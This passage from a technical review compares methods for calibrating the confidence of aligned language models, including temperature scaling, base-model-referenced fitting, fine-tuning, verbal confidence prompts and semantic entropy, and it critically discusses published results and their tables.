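The best temperature also varies between tasks. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures for four assistants twice, once on multiple-choice exam questions and once on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with example responses. They tested both fits on multiple-choice exam questions.

| Model | ECE before scaling | τ from exam questions | Resulting ECE | τ from Alpaca | Resulting ECE |
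|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tülu 3) | 0.178 | 2.18 | 0.022 | 0.53 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 1.42 | 0.029 | 0.85 | 0.095 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 1.98 | 0.059 | 1.48 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 6.44 | 0.056 | 2.00 | 0.274 |

For the first two models, fitting the temperature on Alpaca gave a value below 1, which made overconfident assistants even more confident on the exam questions. This is a severe test because Alpaca differs from an exam in both format and subject.

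*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether calibration carries over to a new benchmark. Assistants from four model families were calibrated on a mixture of three exam benchmarks and tested on a fourth, the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error (ECE) for every model, from 0.121 to 0.068 for Tülu 3. A temperature can therefore carry over to similar questions, but a general assistant also receives very different ones.

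### The base model as a reference

Fitting a temperature for every task requires labelled questions for every task, which are expensive in fields such as medicine. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, replace the labels with a base model. Base models tend to be well calibrated, so their probabilities indicate how confident an assistant should be. The obvious approach is to choose the τ that brings the assistant's probabilities *q* closest to the base model's probabilities *p*, averaged over unlabelled questions. The distance for one question is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

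$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i(\tau)}.$$

When Luo and colleagues tried this, the assistants became underconfident because the two models sometimes choose different answers, and the base model's confidence then describes its own answer rather than the assistant's. Suppose the models disagree on 20% of questions, and on those the assistant is right 60% of the time and the base model 20%. Even if the base model is perfectly calibrated and the assistant's average confidence matches the base model's, that average will be 8 points below the assistant's accuracy.

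Disagreements between the base model and the assistant also raise the temperature. If the base model gives the assistant's answer little probability, flattening the assistant's distribution usually brings it closer to the base model's. Luo and colleagues argue that the best temperature for a question is infinite whenever the base model gives the assistant's answer a probability below 1/*K*.

This holds for two options but not always for more. If the assistant's raw scores are 3, 2.9, 0 and 0 and the base model's probabilities are 0.20, 0.78, 0.01 and 0.01, a finite temperature fits better, because the assistant already ranks the base model's choice a close second. Still, the general tendency is real. When the researchers fitted the temperature of one assistant, Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, on disagreements alone, it kept climbing.

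Their method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), therefore fits τ only on questions where both models choose the same answer. The table compares its ECE with that of ordinary temperature scaling, which uses labels. MedMCQA contains medical exam questions, and MathQA contains mathematics problems.

| Assistant | Benchmark | ECE before | DACA | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
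| Qwen3-8B | MMLU | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma-3-12B | MMLU | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3-70B | MedMCQA | 0.198 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MathQA | 0.152 | 0.075 | 0.030 |
| GPT-4o | MedMCQA | 0.212 | 0.070 | not reported |

DACA mostly matches the labelled method. Its small lead on MMLU means little, because the researchers fitted a separate temperature for each of 57 subjects and had few labelled questions for each. On MathQA, the labelled method does much better than DACA with an assistant specialised in mathematics.

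DACA also reduced the ECE of all three Tülu 3 checkpoints on MedMCQA to 0.06 or less, from 0.149 after fine-tuning on examples, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after training with checkable rewards. For free-form answers, Luo and colleagues applied DACA to P(True). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this reduced the ECE of the assistant version of Qwen2.5-32B from 0.310 to 0.052.

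The method needs answer probabilities from both the assistant and the base model, but not the assistant's weights. The base model can come from another developer. The GPT-4o result in the table used the base version of Gemma-3-12B, and two smaller base models gave an ECE of about 0.08.

Luo and colleagues fitted and tested each temperature on the same benchmark, so their results don't show whether a temperature fitted on one task would work on another. Refitting takes little effort, however, because it needs no labels. A greater weakness is that the temperature is fitted only on questions the models answer the same way but is then applied to all questions.

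They also report higher accuracy among answers above a fixed confidence threshold. This could be because lower confidence scores leave fewer answers above the threshold, rather than because the scores separate right from wrong answers better.

### Further training on questions with known answers

Further training can change the model's answers and their ranking, which a temperature cannot do for a yes-or-no score. Xiao and colleagues propose calibration-aware fine-tuning, which trains a finished assistant to minimise the negative log-probability of the right option. This penalises confident errors most. The loss is 4.6 if the assistant gives the right option a probability of 1%, and 1.2 if it gives 30%.

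They trained on 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA, then tested on 2,000 others from the same benchmarks and 2,000 from ARC-Challenge. Each cell shows the ECE before any repair, after temperature scaling and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Same benchmarks | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tülu 3) | 0.195, 0.113, 0.024 | 0.121, 0.068, 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142, 0.060, 0.038 | 0.085, 0.022, 0.033 |
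| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156, 0.067, 0.054 | 0.133, 0.116, 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201, 0.080, 0.065 | 0.132, 0.099, 0.042 |

Fine-tuning beats temperature scaling for all four models on the benchmarks used for training. On ARC-Challenge, it is clearly better for two models and slightly worse for the other two. But temperature scaling does better for every model on the training benchmarks when measured by class-wise ECE, which checks the probabilities of all the options, not just the chosen one.

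The repaired models kept most of the benefits of alignment training. GPT-4, acting as a judge, chose the repaired model's response over the original's in 46% to 62% of cases, depending on the model. Scores on Arena-Hard, another test of response quality, changed by less than one point. The method requires access to the model's weights, and Xiao and colleagues tested its effect on calibration only with multiple-choice questions.

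### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Xiao and colleagues also argue that calibration and accuracy conflict beyond a certain point. They define this threshold as the highest accuracy that a given kind of model can reach with zero calibration error. A model below the threshold, in what they call the calibratable regime, can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while a model above it, in the non-calibratable regime, must have some calibration error.

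This follows from the definition, so the important question is where the threshold lies, which the researchers leave open. The conflict also can't apply to every way of producing a confidence score. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy reduces ECE to zero at any accuracy, as the uniform 80% did in the example with 100 yes-or-no questions. So the argument limits, at most, the probabilities that come straight from a trained model.

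Their evidence comes from a second version of the training, which also teaches the model to predict the text of the questions. For Tülu 3, this version raised accuracy on the training benchmarks from 62.3% to 83.4%, compared with 64.1% under the first version. But its ECE was 0.090, compared with 0.024 for the first version, even though it adds a term that pulls the confidence in each bin toward the bin's accuracy. That term isn't enough on its own, because without the rest of the loss it drove a model to random guessing, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

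The extra accuracy didn't carry over to ARC-Challenge, where both versions of the training gave about 80%. The second version had evidently learned something specific to its training benchmarks. Ordinary overfitting could also raise accuracy while worsening calibration, so the results don't establish a fundamental limit.

### Supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared three kinds of further training on the same assistant, Qwen3-4B, whose original training ended with reinforcement learning. The three methods were supervised fine-tuning on correct outputs, DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several sampled answers to the same question against each other. The researchers drew 5,000 examples from each of seven benchmark tasks and trained for 1,600 steps with each method.

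Four of the tasks require choosing a label, so the model's confidence was the probability it gave to the chosen label. For mathematics problems and trivia questions, the model wrote an answer and then judged whether that answer was correct. Its confidence on these was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
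|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The most significant result is that supervised fine-tuning raised AUROC on TriviaQA without supporting documents from 0.829 to 0.908. Confidence in this test is a yes-or-no score, so no choice of temperature could have improved the ranking. The model was trained to judge both right and wrong answers, which gave it information about errors that a single temperature can't encode.

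GRPO and DPO both lowered the original assistant's ECE, and only DPO lowered its AUROC, although Xie and colleagues state that both methods made confidence less reliable. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. The DPO comparison is also weak because the rejected response for mathematics and trivia was an empty string, which teaches the model little about telling a good answer from a bad one.

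The confidence scores differ more clearly. Xie and colleagues sorted the TriviaQA answers by confidence into ten equal groups. In the fifth group from the bottom, all three versions of the assistant got about 44% to 45% of answers right, but average confidence was 1.00 for the original, 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.01 after GRPO. Reinforcement learning had pushed the scores to the extremes, which can make a model underconfident as well as overconfident.

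This happens because GRPO gave a judgement 1 point if it was correct and 0 otherwise. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, always judging it "Yes" earns 0.6 points on average, while saying "Yes" 60% of the time earns 0.52. The average reward is therefore highest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 1, whereas the loss in supervised fine-tuning is lowest at a probability of 0.6. Rewards that score the stated confidence can remove this incentive.

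Supervised fine-tuning can also damage an assistant if the examples don't resemble its usual output. Fine-tuning on the worked solutions supplied with the GSM8K mathematics benchmark lowered an assistant's accuracy on that benchmark from 92.5% to 83.1%. Fine-tuning on correct solutions that the assistant had written itself, a technique called self-distillation, raised it to 94.6%.

Better confidence scores make thresholds more useful. In one experiment, the model consulted documents only when its confidence in a trivia answer was below a set threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions the original assistant looked up only from 25% to 31%, because so few of its scores fell between the extremes. For the fine-tuned version, the share rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the fine-tuned version looked up 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy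 gain from looking up all of them. When both versions looked up about a fifth of the questions, their accuracy gains were similar: 8.3 points for the fine-tuned version and 7.9 for the original.

This repair requires access to the model's weights. Xie and colleagues tested it only on the benchmarks they had used for training and didn't compare it with temperature scaling, so it is unclear how much of the drop in ECE they could have achieved with temperature scaling alone.

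### Bilevel training for unfamiliar tasks

Jin and colleagues designed their method, CALM, for tasks on which nobody has fitted anything. It replaces the single temperature with a multiplier and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, and adjusts these together with the model's weights. Writing α for all the multipliers and offsets, θ for the weights and *f* for the resulting probabilities, the two nested problems are

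$$\max_{\alpha}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\bigl(f_{\alpha,\theta(\alpha)}(\cdot \mid x_m)\bigr), \qquad \theta(\alpha) \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log f_{\alpha,\theta}(y_n \mid x_n).$$

The inner problem, on the right, trains the weights to predict the known answers. The outer problem finds the adjustments that spread out the predictions on *M* unlabeled held-out questions as much as possible, measured by the entropy *H*. Solving the inner problem fully at each step would take too much compute, so CALM approximates the solution with 20 training steps. A run takes about two hours on one GPU for a model of this size, compared with less than a minute for temperature scaling.

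The reasoning is that aligned models are overconfident and a uniform distribution is underconfident, so an aligned model moving toward uniform may pass a point where its confidence matches its accuracy. However, the entropy objective doesn't identify that point. The inner problem and the learning rates limit how far the model moves.

Jin and colleagues trained on Alpaca and tested on exam questions, the setting in which temperature scaling had failed for two models.

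| Model | ECE before | ECE with CALM | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tülu 3) | 0.178 | 0.105 | 66.8% and 64.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.038 | 44.7% and 45.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.088 | 59.7% and 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.082 | 59.8% and 51.6% |

CALM reduced ECE for all four models, but Mistral lost eight points of accuracy. Mistral's ECE also varied widely across three random seeds, with a mean of 0.149 and a standard deviation of 0.121. Tülu 3 was nearly as unstable, while the other two models hardly varied. When labelled exam questions were available for fitting, plain temperature scaling gave every model a lower ECE than CALM did.

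For free-form answers, the researchers trained on PopQA and tested on 300 TriviaQA questions. They measured confidence as the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed in meaning. The average calibration error fell from 0.085 to 0.067, though it barely changed for OLMo.

The same experiments include a rerun of calibration-aware fine-tuning that did far worse than the original. When trained and tested on exam questions, all four models had an ECE of about 0.24, whereas Xiao and colleagues had reported 0.024 to 0.065. The two papers share several authors, but the rerun used a learning rate 20 times higher and a different form of the loss, so it is weak evidence about the method as first published.

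CALM needs access to the model's weights, and its advantage on unfamiliar tasks may be smaller than it appears in the table. Jin and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave each model the lowest ECE, and the scores they list for those settings are identical to the final test results. This suggests that they chose the settings using labelled questions from the new task. If so, the test doesn't show how well CALM would do without such labels.

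## Asking the assistant how sure it is

Most of the repairs in the previous section need an assistant's answer probabilities or its weights, and many commercial assistants provide neither. But anyone can ask an assistant how sure it is. The confidence it states is informative but usually too high, and it changes with the wording of the question and with who seems to have given the answer.

### Three ways of asking

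Suppose an assistant has named Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan, and a researcher wants to know how confident it is in that answer. The table shows the three usual ways of asking.

| Method | Sample prompt | How the reply becomes a number |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | "Question: What is the capital of Saskatchewan? Proposed answer: Saskatoon. Is this (A) true or (B) false?" | The probability the model gives to "(A)" as its next token |
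| Percentage | "From 0% to 100%, how likely is it that this answer is right?" | "70%" becomes 0.7 |
| Word from a scale | "How confident are you in this answer? Choose from: very low, low, medium, high, very high." | Each expression has a fixed value, such as 1 for "very high" |

P(True) is a probability that the model computes but doesn't print. If the developer hides token probabilities, a researcher can estimate P(True) by asking the same question many times and counting how often the model replies "True". The other two methods produce verbal confidence, which means the model writes out its estimate.

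Turning a model's verbal expressions of confidence into numbers requires a convention. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use seven expressions and space them evenly from 0 to 1. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried two other conventions in *Just Ask for Calibration*. The first gives each expression the probability that 123 people assigned to it in an online survey. The second uses how often the model was right when it chose that expression, measured on separate questions. It also corrects the model's overconfidence, but it requires questions with known answers.

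### Early results

P(True) comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study of Anthropic's base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The models judged their own answers to tasks that included trivia questions, arithmetic problems and programming. P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50% without worked examples in the prompt, but reasonably calibrated with 20 examples. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them improved its judgement of short answers, but helped less with code and long solutions.

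Answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are harder for it to judge because they lie close to its boundary between plausible and implausible. A base model has no chat turns and no explicit way to tell its own text from someone else's, so the difficulty could come from which answers it produces, even if it doesn't recognize them as its own.

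The same researchers trained an additional output to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. After training on trivia, this output had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a story-completion task.

Tian and colleagues studied assistants trained with RLHF. They compared the probabilities each model stated with an estimate from its own sampled answers, the share of ten that agreed with the most common one. The questions came from TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA. Each cell in the table gives the ECE for the sampled estimate, for one guess with a stated probability, and for the best of four guesses with stated probabilities.

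| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140, 0.068, 0.054 | 0.256, 0.234, 0.065 | 0.451, 0.389, 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078, 0.024, 0.041 | 0.219, 0.201, 0.056 | 0.445, 0.350, 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074, 0.049, 0.075 | 0.216, 0.265, 0.151 | 0.432, 0.440, 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089, 0.072, 0.072 | 0.181, 0.204, 0.048 | 0.409, 0.345, 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151, 0.071, 0.069 | 0.266, 0.196, 0.105 | 0.405, 0.386, 0.231 |

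Asking for a single guess with a stated probability gave lower ECE than sampling in 12 of the 15 comparisons, and asking for four guesses did in 14. On SciQ and TruthfulQA, most of the improvement came from asking for four guesses. The researchers compare this to advising people to consider the opposite of what they believe. P(True), which was also estimated by sampling and was tested only on ChatGPT, did worse than the sampled answer distribution on all three benchmarks.

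Asking for more guesses improved calibration much more than it improved the ranking of answers. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by discarding the least confident answers step by step and averaging the accuracy of the rest. For GPT-4 on SciQ, this measure was 0.843 with one guess and 0.815 with four, while ECE fell from 0.201 to 0.056. The four-guess prompt mainly lowered the model's stated confidence.

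### Stated numbers cluster near the top

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported less favorable results. They tested five models on eight benchmarks covering common sense, arithmetic, symbolic reasoning, law and business ethics. Most stated confidences fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and the researchers suggest that the models imitate how people talk about confidence. Average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, and even GPT-4 had an average AUROC of only 0.627.

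These results don't contradict those of Tian and colleagues, who found only that stated numbers were better calibrated than sampled ones. GPT-4's stated confidence was still poorly calibrated on TruthfulQA, with a single-guess ECE of 0.350.

When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on the GSM8K mathematics problems, it stated 100% confidence in every answer and got 93.6% of them right. Its ECE was only 0.064, even though its stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

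Xiong and colleagues also tried a prompt they call self-probing. The model answers in one chat, and the researchers show it the question and answer in a new chat and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. For GPT-4, this gave the most consistent advantage over asking for an answer and a confidence together. For GPT-3.5, asking for several guesses worked best. Agreement among five sampled answers separated GPT-3.5's right and wrong answers better than its stated confidence did, with an average AUROC of 0.730 compared with 0.564.

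### Eighty models compared

The models in these early studies are now several generations old. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 newer ones on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A single prompt asked for a brief explanation, an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100, and hedged wording if the model was unsure. From each reply, the researchers took three scores:

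- the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the response
- the stated number
- a score for the hedging, assigned by a second model, Llama 4 Maverick, after the researchers had removed the stated number

On average, the hedging score beat the next-best method by about 10% on both ECE and AUROC, but its advantage varies greatly between models. Each cell below gives the results for token probabilities, the stated number and hedging, with a dash where no token probabilities were available.

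| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.074, 0.176, 0.166 | 0.684, 0.748, 0.748 |
| Grok 3 (beta) | 0.164, 0.081, 0.097 | 0.703, 0.790, 0.774 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | –, 0.055, 0.094 | –, 0.776, 0.741 |
| Mistral-7B (v0.1) | 0.606, 0.677, 0.341 | 0.486, 0.495, 0.760 |
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 0.694, 0.782, 0.298 | 0.514, 0.513, 0.754 |

For the strong models, stated numbers separate right from wrong answers at least as well as hedges do. The hedging score has its largest advantage on weak models, and Tao and colleagues give a reason that has little to do with hedging. Small models often ignore the required format, and the judge tends to give low confidence to such replies, many of which are wrong.

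The judge is instructed to rate only the certainty expressed, but it also reads the question and the explanation, so it may give a lower rating when it detects a bad argument. The researchers checked the judge on invented sentences containing phrases such as "highly likely". This showed that it can interpret hedges, but didn't test whether errors in an argument affect its ratings. The token score averages over the whole response, so it partly measures how predictable the explanation's wording is. About 17% of replies were excluded because a program couldn't extract an answer or a confidence.

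Tao and colleagues also report that alignment training improved all three scores in the Qwen3 family, whereas the results described earlier showed it making calibration worse. Their test requires a model to follow a fairly elaborate format, which favors assistants over base models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used simpler prompts on two Qwen3 models and found that the assistants had higher ECE than the base models, whether confidence was measured by P(True), percentages or words.

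### The same answer from two speakers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that the chat format adds confidence because models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. To test this, they presented each of the four options of an MMLU question as the answer, in the assistant's turn in one version and in the user's message in the other. They then asked the model how confident it was in that answer.

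This design controls for the difficulty that Kadavath and colleagues noticed, since both versions contain the same answers. It also gives "own" a narrow sense, because the researchers supplied every answer and the model would have chosen only one of the four options itself.

Each cell in the table gives the increase in average confidence, then the increase in ECE, when the answer appeared as the assistant's.

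| Model | P(True) | Percentage | Word from a scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.134, 0.072 | 0.081, 0.076 | 0.237, 0.235 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.110, 0.091 | 0.015, 0.020 | 0.025, 0.025 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.164, 0.002 | 0.195, 0.193 | 0.416, 0.411 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.070, 0.045 | 0.354, 0.347 | 0.461, 0.436 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.312, 0.252 | 0.121, 0.121 | 0.273, 0.268 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.158, 0.126 | 0.321, 0.315 | 0.198, 0.191 |
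| Average | 0.158, 0.098 | 0.181, 0.179 | 0.268, 0.261 |

Confidence was statistically significantly higher for the assistant's answers in all 18 cases. Expected calibration error (ECE) also rose in every case, significantly in 15. The size of the effect varied much more than its direction. The larger Llama model's percentages and word ratings hardly changed, while the larger Qwen model's word ratings rose by almost half the scale.

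Assistants are known for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. That tendency would have produced the opposite result, higher confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose that a model treats text in its own turn as something it would have written only if confident.

However, the versions differ in wording as well as speaker, so some of the effect may come from the wording. The prompts for percentages and words refer to "your answer" when it is the assistant's and "the answer" when it is the user's. The opening line gives an instruction to answer the question in one version and announces a question "with answer" in the other.

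The pattern also appeared when the prompt contained a single answer and no list of options. On GSM8K, average confidence was 0.101 to 0.195 higher for the assistant's answers, depending on how the model was asked. The increase was 0.080 to 0.109 on TruthfulQA and 0.075 to 0.196 on an open-ended version of MMLU. Two of the larger models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma 3 27B, showed little change on GSM8K. For GPT-5.2, a proprietary model, the increases on MMLU were 0.076 for P(True), 0.112 for percentages and 0.222 for words.

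### Presenting the answer as the user's

The proposed remedy is a program that waits for the assistant to answer, then puts the question and the answer into a user message and asks the assistant how confident it is in the answer. This takes one extra request and needs no training or labelled questions. It resembles the self-probing prompt of Xiong and colleagues, which also moves the answer out of the conversation that produced it.

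The next table compares average ECE on MMLU for the six base models and for their assistants in both versions.

| Way of asking | Base model | Answer as the assistant's | Answer as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Word from a scale | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

The remedy removes about half of the calibration gap between the assistants and the base models for P(True) and most of it for percentages. When they express confidence in words, the assistants end up better calibrated than the base models, although an ECE of 0.429 is still very poor.

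### Why asking looks worse than token probabilities here

These figures seem to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that asking assistants for their confidence usually improved calibration. The same six assistants had an average ECE of 0.220 when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the probabilities of the letters A to D in the chat format, and 0.608 when they asked for a percentage in the usual way.

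The main reason is that Tian and colleagues scored only the answer the model chose, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options, three of which are always wrong. Suppose an assistant chooses the right option 75% of the time and states 90% confidence in any answer it is shown. Its ECE is 0.15 on its chosen answers but 0.65 on all four options, because only 25% of those are right.

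Letter probabilities don't have this problem because they can't add up to more than 100% for one question, while separate ratings can. The average total over the four options was between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the assistant's answers and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's, depending on how the assistant was asked.

The two studies therefore measure different things. Scores on the answers a model chooses are closer to what an ordinary user needs, while scores on all four options test whether the model can recognise a wrong answer, which matters when people ask an assistant to check someone else's work.

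### Better judgement or lower numbers

The remedy might work because the model judges an answer more accurately when it appears to come from someone else, and so lowers its confidence mainly in wrong answers. Or the model might state lower numbers for every answer, which would improve calibration because the original numbers were far too high.

The drop in ECE doesn't show whether confidence fell on right answers or wrong ones. When a model is overconfident almost everywhere, ECE falls by about as much as average confidence does in either case. With percentages, average confidence fell by 0.181 and ECE by 0.179. With words, they fell by 0.268 and 0.261. Lower confidence doesn't always improve calibration much. With P(True) in the smaller Qwen model, confidence fell by 0.164 but ECE fell by only 0.002.

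The Brier score is more informative because it also depends on how well the ratings separate right options from wrong ones. Since exactly one option in four is right, a program that gave every option 25% would have a Brier score of

$$0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875.$$

Only one of the 18 combinations of model and way of asking beats this score when the answer is presented as the assistant's. Five do when it is presented as the user's, but none of those five uses percentages. So most of the repaired ratings are still less accurate than using the same number for every question.

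The two Qwen models are exceptions. With the remedy, the Brier scores of their word ratings fell from 0.476 and 0.492 to 0.060 and 0.064, so the new ratings clearly separated right options from wrong ones. Even this large improvement doesn't prove better judgement, because the original ratings might have put the options in nearly the same order, but all near the top of the scale.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared the changes in confidence for right and wrong options. The changes mostly overlapped, which suggests that confidence was lowered generally. But one cluster of wrong options was rated near zero when presented as the user's answers and up to 60% when presented as the assistant's, which suggests a real correction. This pattern is ambiguous too, because a rating near zero has more room to rise than one that is already high. Older results on self-probing and similar prompts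 lean toward a general lowering, because Xiong and colleagues found that these prompts improved calibration but only modestly improved the separation of right and wrong answers.

AUROC would be the most direct test because it depends only on the order of the ratings, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report it. A higher AUROC for the user version would show that the model had judged the answers better. A second test would be to adjust the assistant-version ratings with an order-preserving formula fitted on separate questions, then compare the two versions' Brier scores. If the user version still had the lower score, general overconfidence couldn't explain the whole difference. Both tests should use only the model's chosen answers and word the question identically in the two versions.

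If the remedy only lowers the assistant's stated confidence, developers can use it as a substitute for temperature scaling that needs no labelled questions. If it also ranks the answers more accurately by how likely they are to be right, it can help users decide which ones to check first.

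## Sampling several answers and comparing their meanings

The confidence an assistant states depends on how someone asks for it. An alternative is to ask the original question several times and check whether the answers agree. This also works through an ordinary chat interface, and it doesn't rely on the model's rating of its own answer. But assistants rarely phrase an answer the same way twice, so a program has to compare meanings instead of words.

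The best-known measure of this kind is semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reported a larger test.

### From wordings to meanings

The program samples several answers to the same question and groups them by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each entails the other. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A second language model judges entailment. It is given the question along with the answers, because "Paris" means the same as "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" The program compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. Liang and colleagues list other ways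 to compare meanings, such as asking a model for a graded score or measuring the distance between numerical representations of the sentences.

Finally, the program adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over groups. For a question *x* and groups *C*₁ to *C*_K,

$$P(C_k \mid x) = \sum_{s \in C_k} P(s \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(C_k \mid x)\,\ln P(C_k \mid x).$$

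In principle, the first sum covers every string with a given meaning, but the program has only its samples, so it adds up their probabilities and rescales the totals to sum to one. Farquhar and colleagues also correct for length by averaging over tokens, although they say this has little theoretical justification. A simpler version, discrete semantic entropy, ignores token probabilities and uses the share of samples in each group.

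Suppose an assistant answers a question about the capital of Saskatchewan ten times, each time in different words. Six answers mean Regina, three mean Saskatoon and one means Moose Jaw. The discrete version gives

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Counting every wording separately would give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. It would also give 2.30 if all ten sentences meant Regina, whereas semantic entropy would then be zero.

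A related method, self-consistency, takes the most common answer and can use its share of the samples as a confidence score, here 0.6. Semantic entropy also depends on how the other answers are spread. If the other four named the same wrong city, the entropy would be 0.67, and if they named four different ones, it would be 1.23. Entropy can rank questions by uncertainty, but it isn't a probability of being right, so nobody can check its calibration directly. The share of the largest group can be used as such a probability and checked for calibration.

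### The test in *Nature*

Farquhar and colleagues tested six assistants with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They used 400 test questions from each of five benchmarks, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems. The models answered in full sentences. Some benchmarks supply source passages, but the researchers left these out because the models made too few errors with them to study.

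For each question, the researchers sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to compute the entropy. They sampled another at temperature 0.1 and treated it as the model's real answer. GPT-4 compared this answer with the reference answer. The table gives each score's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, averaged over the 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Score | Needs questions with known answers | AUROC |
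|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.790 |
| P(True), with sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples in the prompt | Yes | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | No | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's last hidden state | Yes | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and the discrete version did about as well. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different benchmark. P(True) improved with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller on today's much larger models.

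Grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 assistant answered 1 October 1998 in some samples and only 1998 in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program counted two meanings and reported high uncertainty, although all the answers were acceptable. Whether the extra detail matters depends on the question.

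### Errors that the samples repeat

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D, when only the random numbers used in sampling change. They say the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception.

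The results of Tian and colleagues in the previous section show this limit. Agreement among ten samples was calibrated much worse on TruthfulQA, whose questions involve common misconceptions, than on ordinary trivia.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations are nonetheless a main source of errors, because semantic entropy beat a trained classifier that could learn to detect other kinds of errors too. This is weak evidence. The classifier was trained on only 400 questions per benchmark and may have been poor at detecting any kind of error.

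Alignment training makes the limit more serious because it increases the number of confident errors. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 such errors from the Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B assistants and drew ten new answers to each question at several temperatures. Each table cell gives the Mistral figure first, then the Qwen figure. The last column shows how well agreement among samples separates confident errors from confident correct answers.

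| Temperature | Errors that persist | Samples with the right answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2%, 96.1% | 1.2%, 0.8% | 0.512, 0.506 |
| 0.5 | 82.6%, 86.8% | 3.8%, 2.6% | 0.528, 0.511 |
| 0.7 | 68.4%, 72.3% | 7.1%, 5.9% | 0.535, 0.516 |
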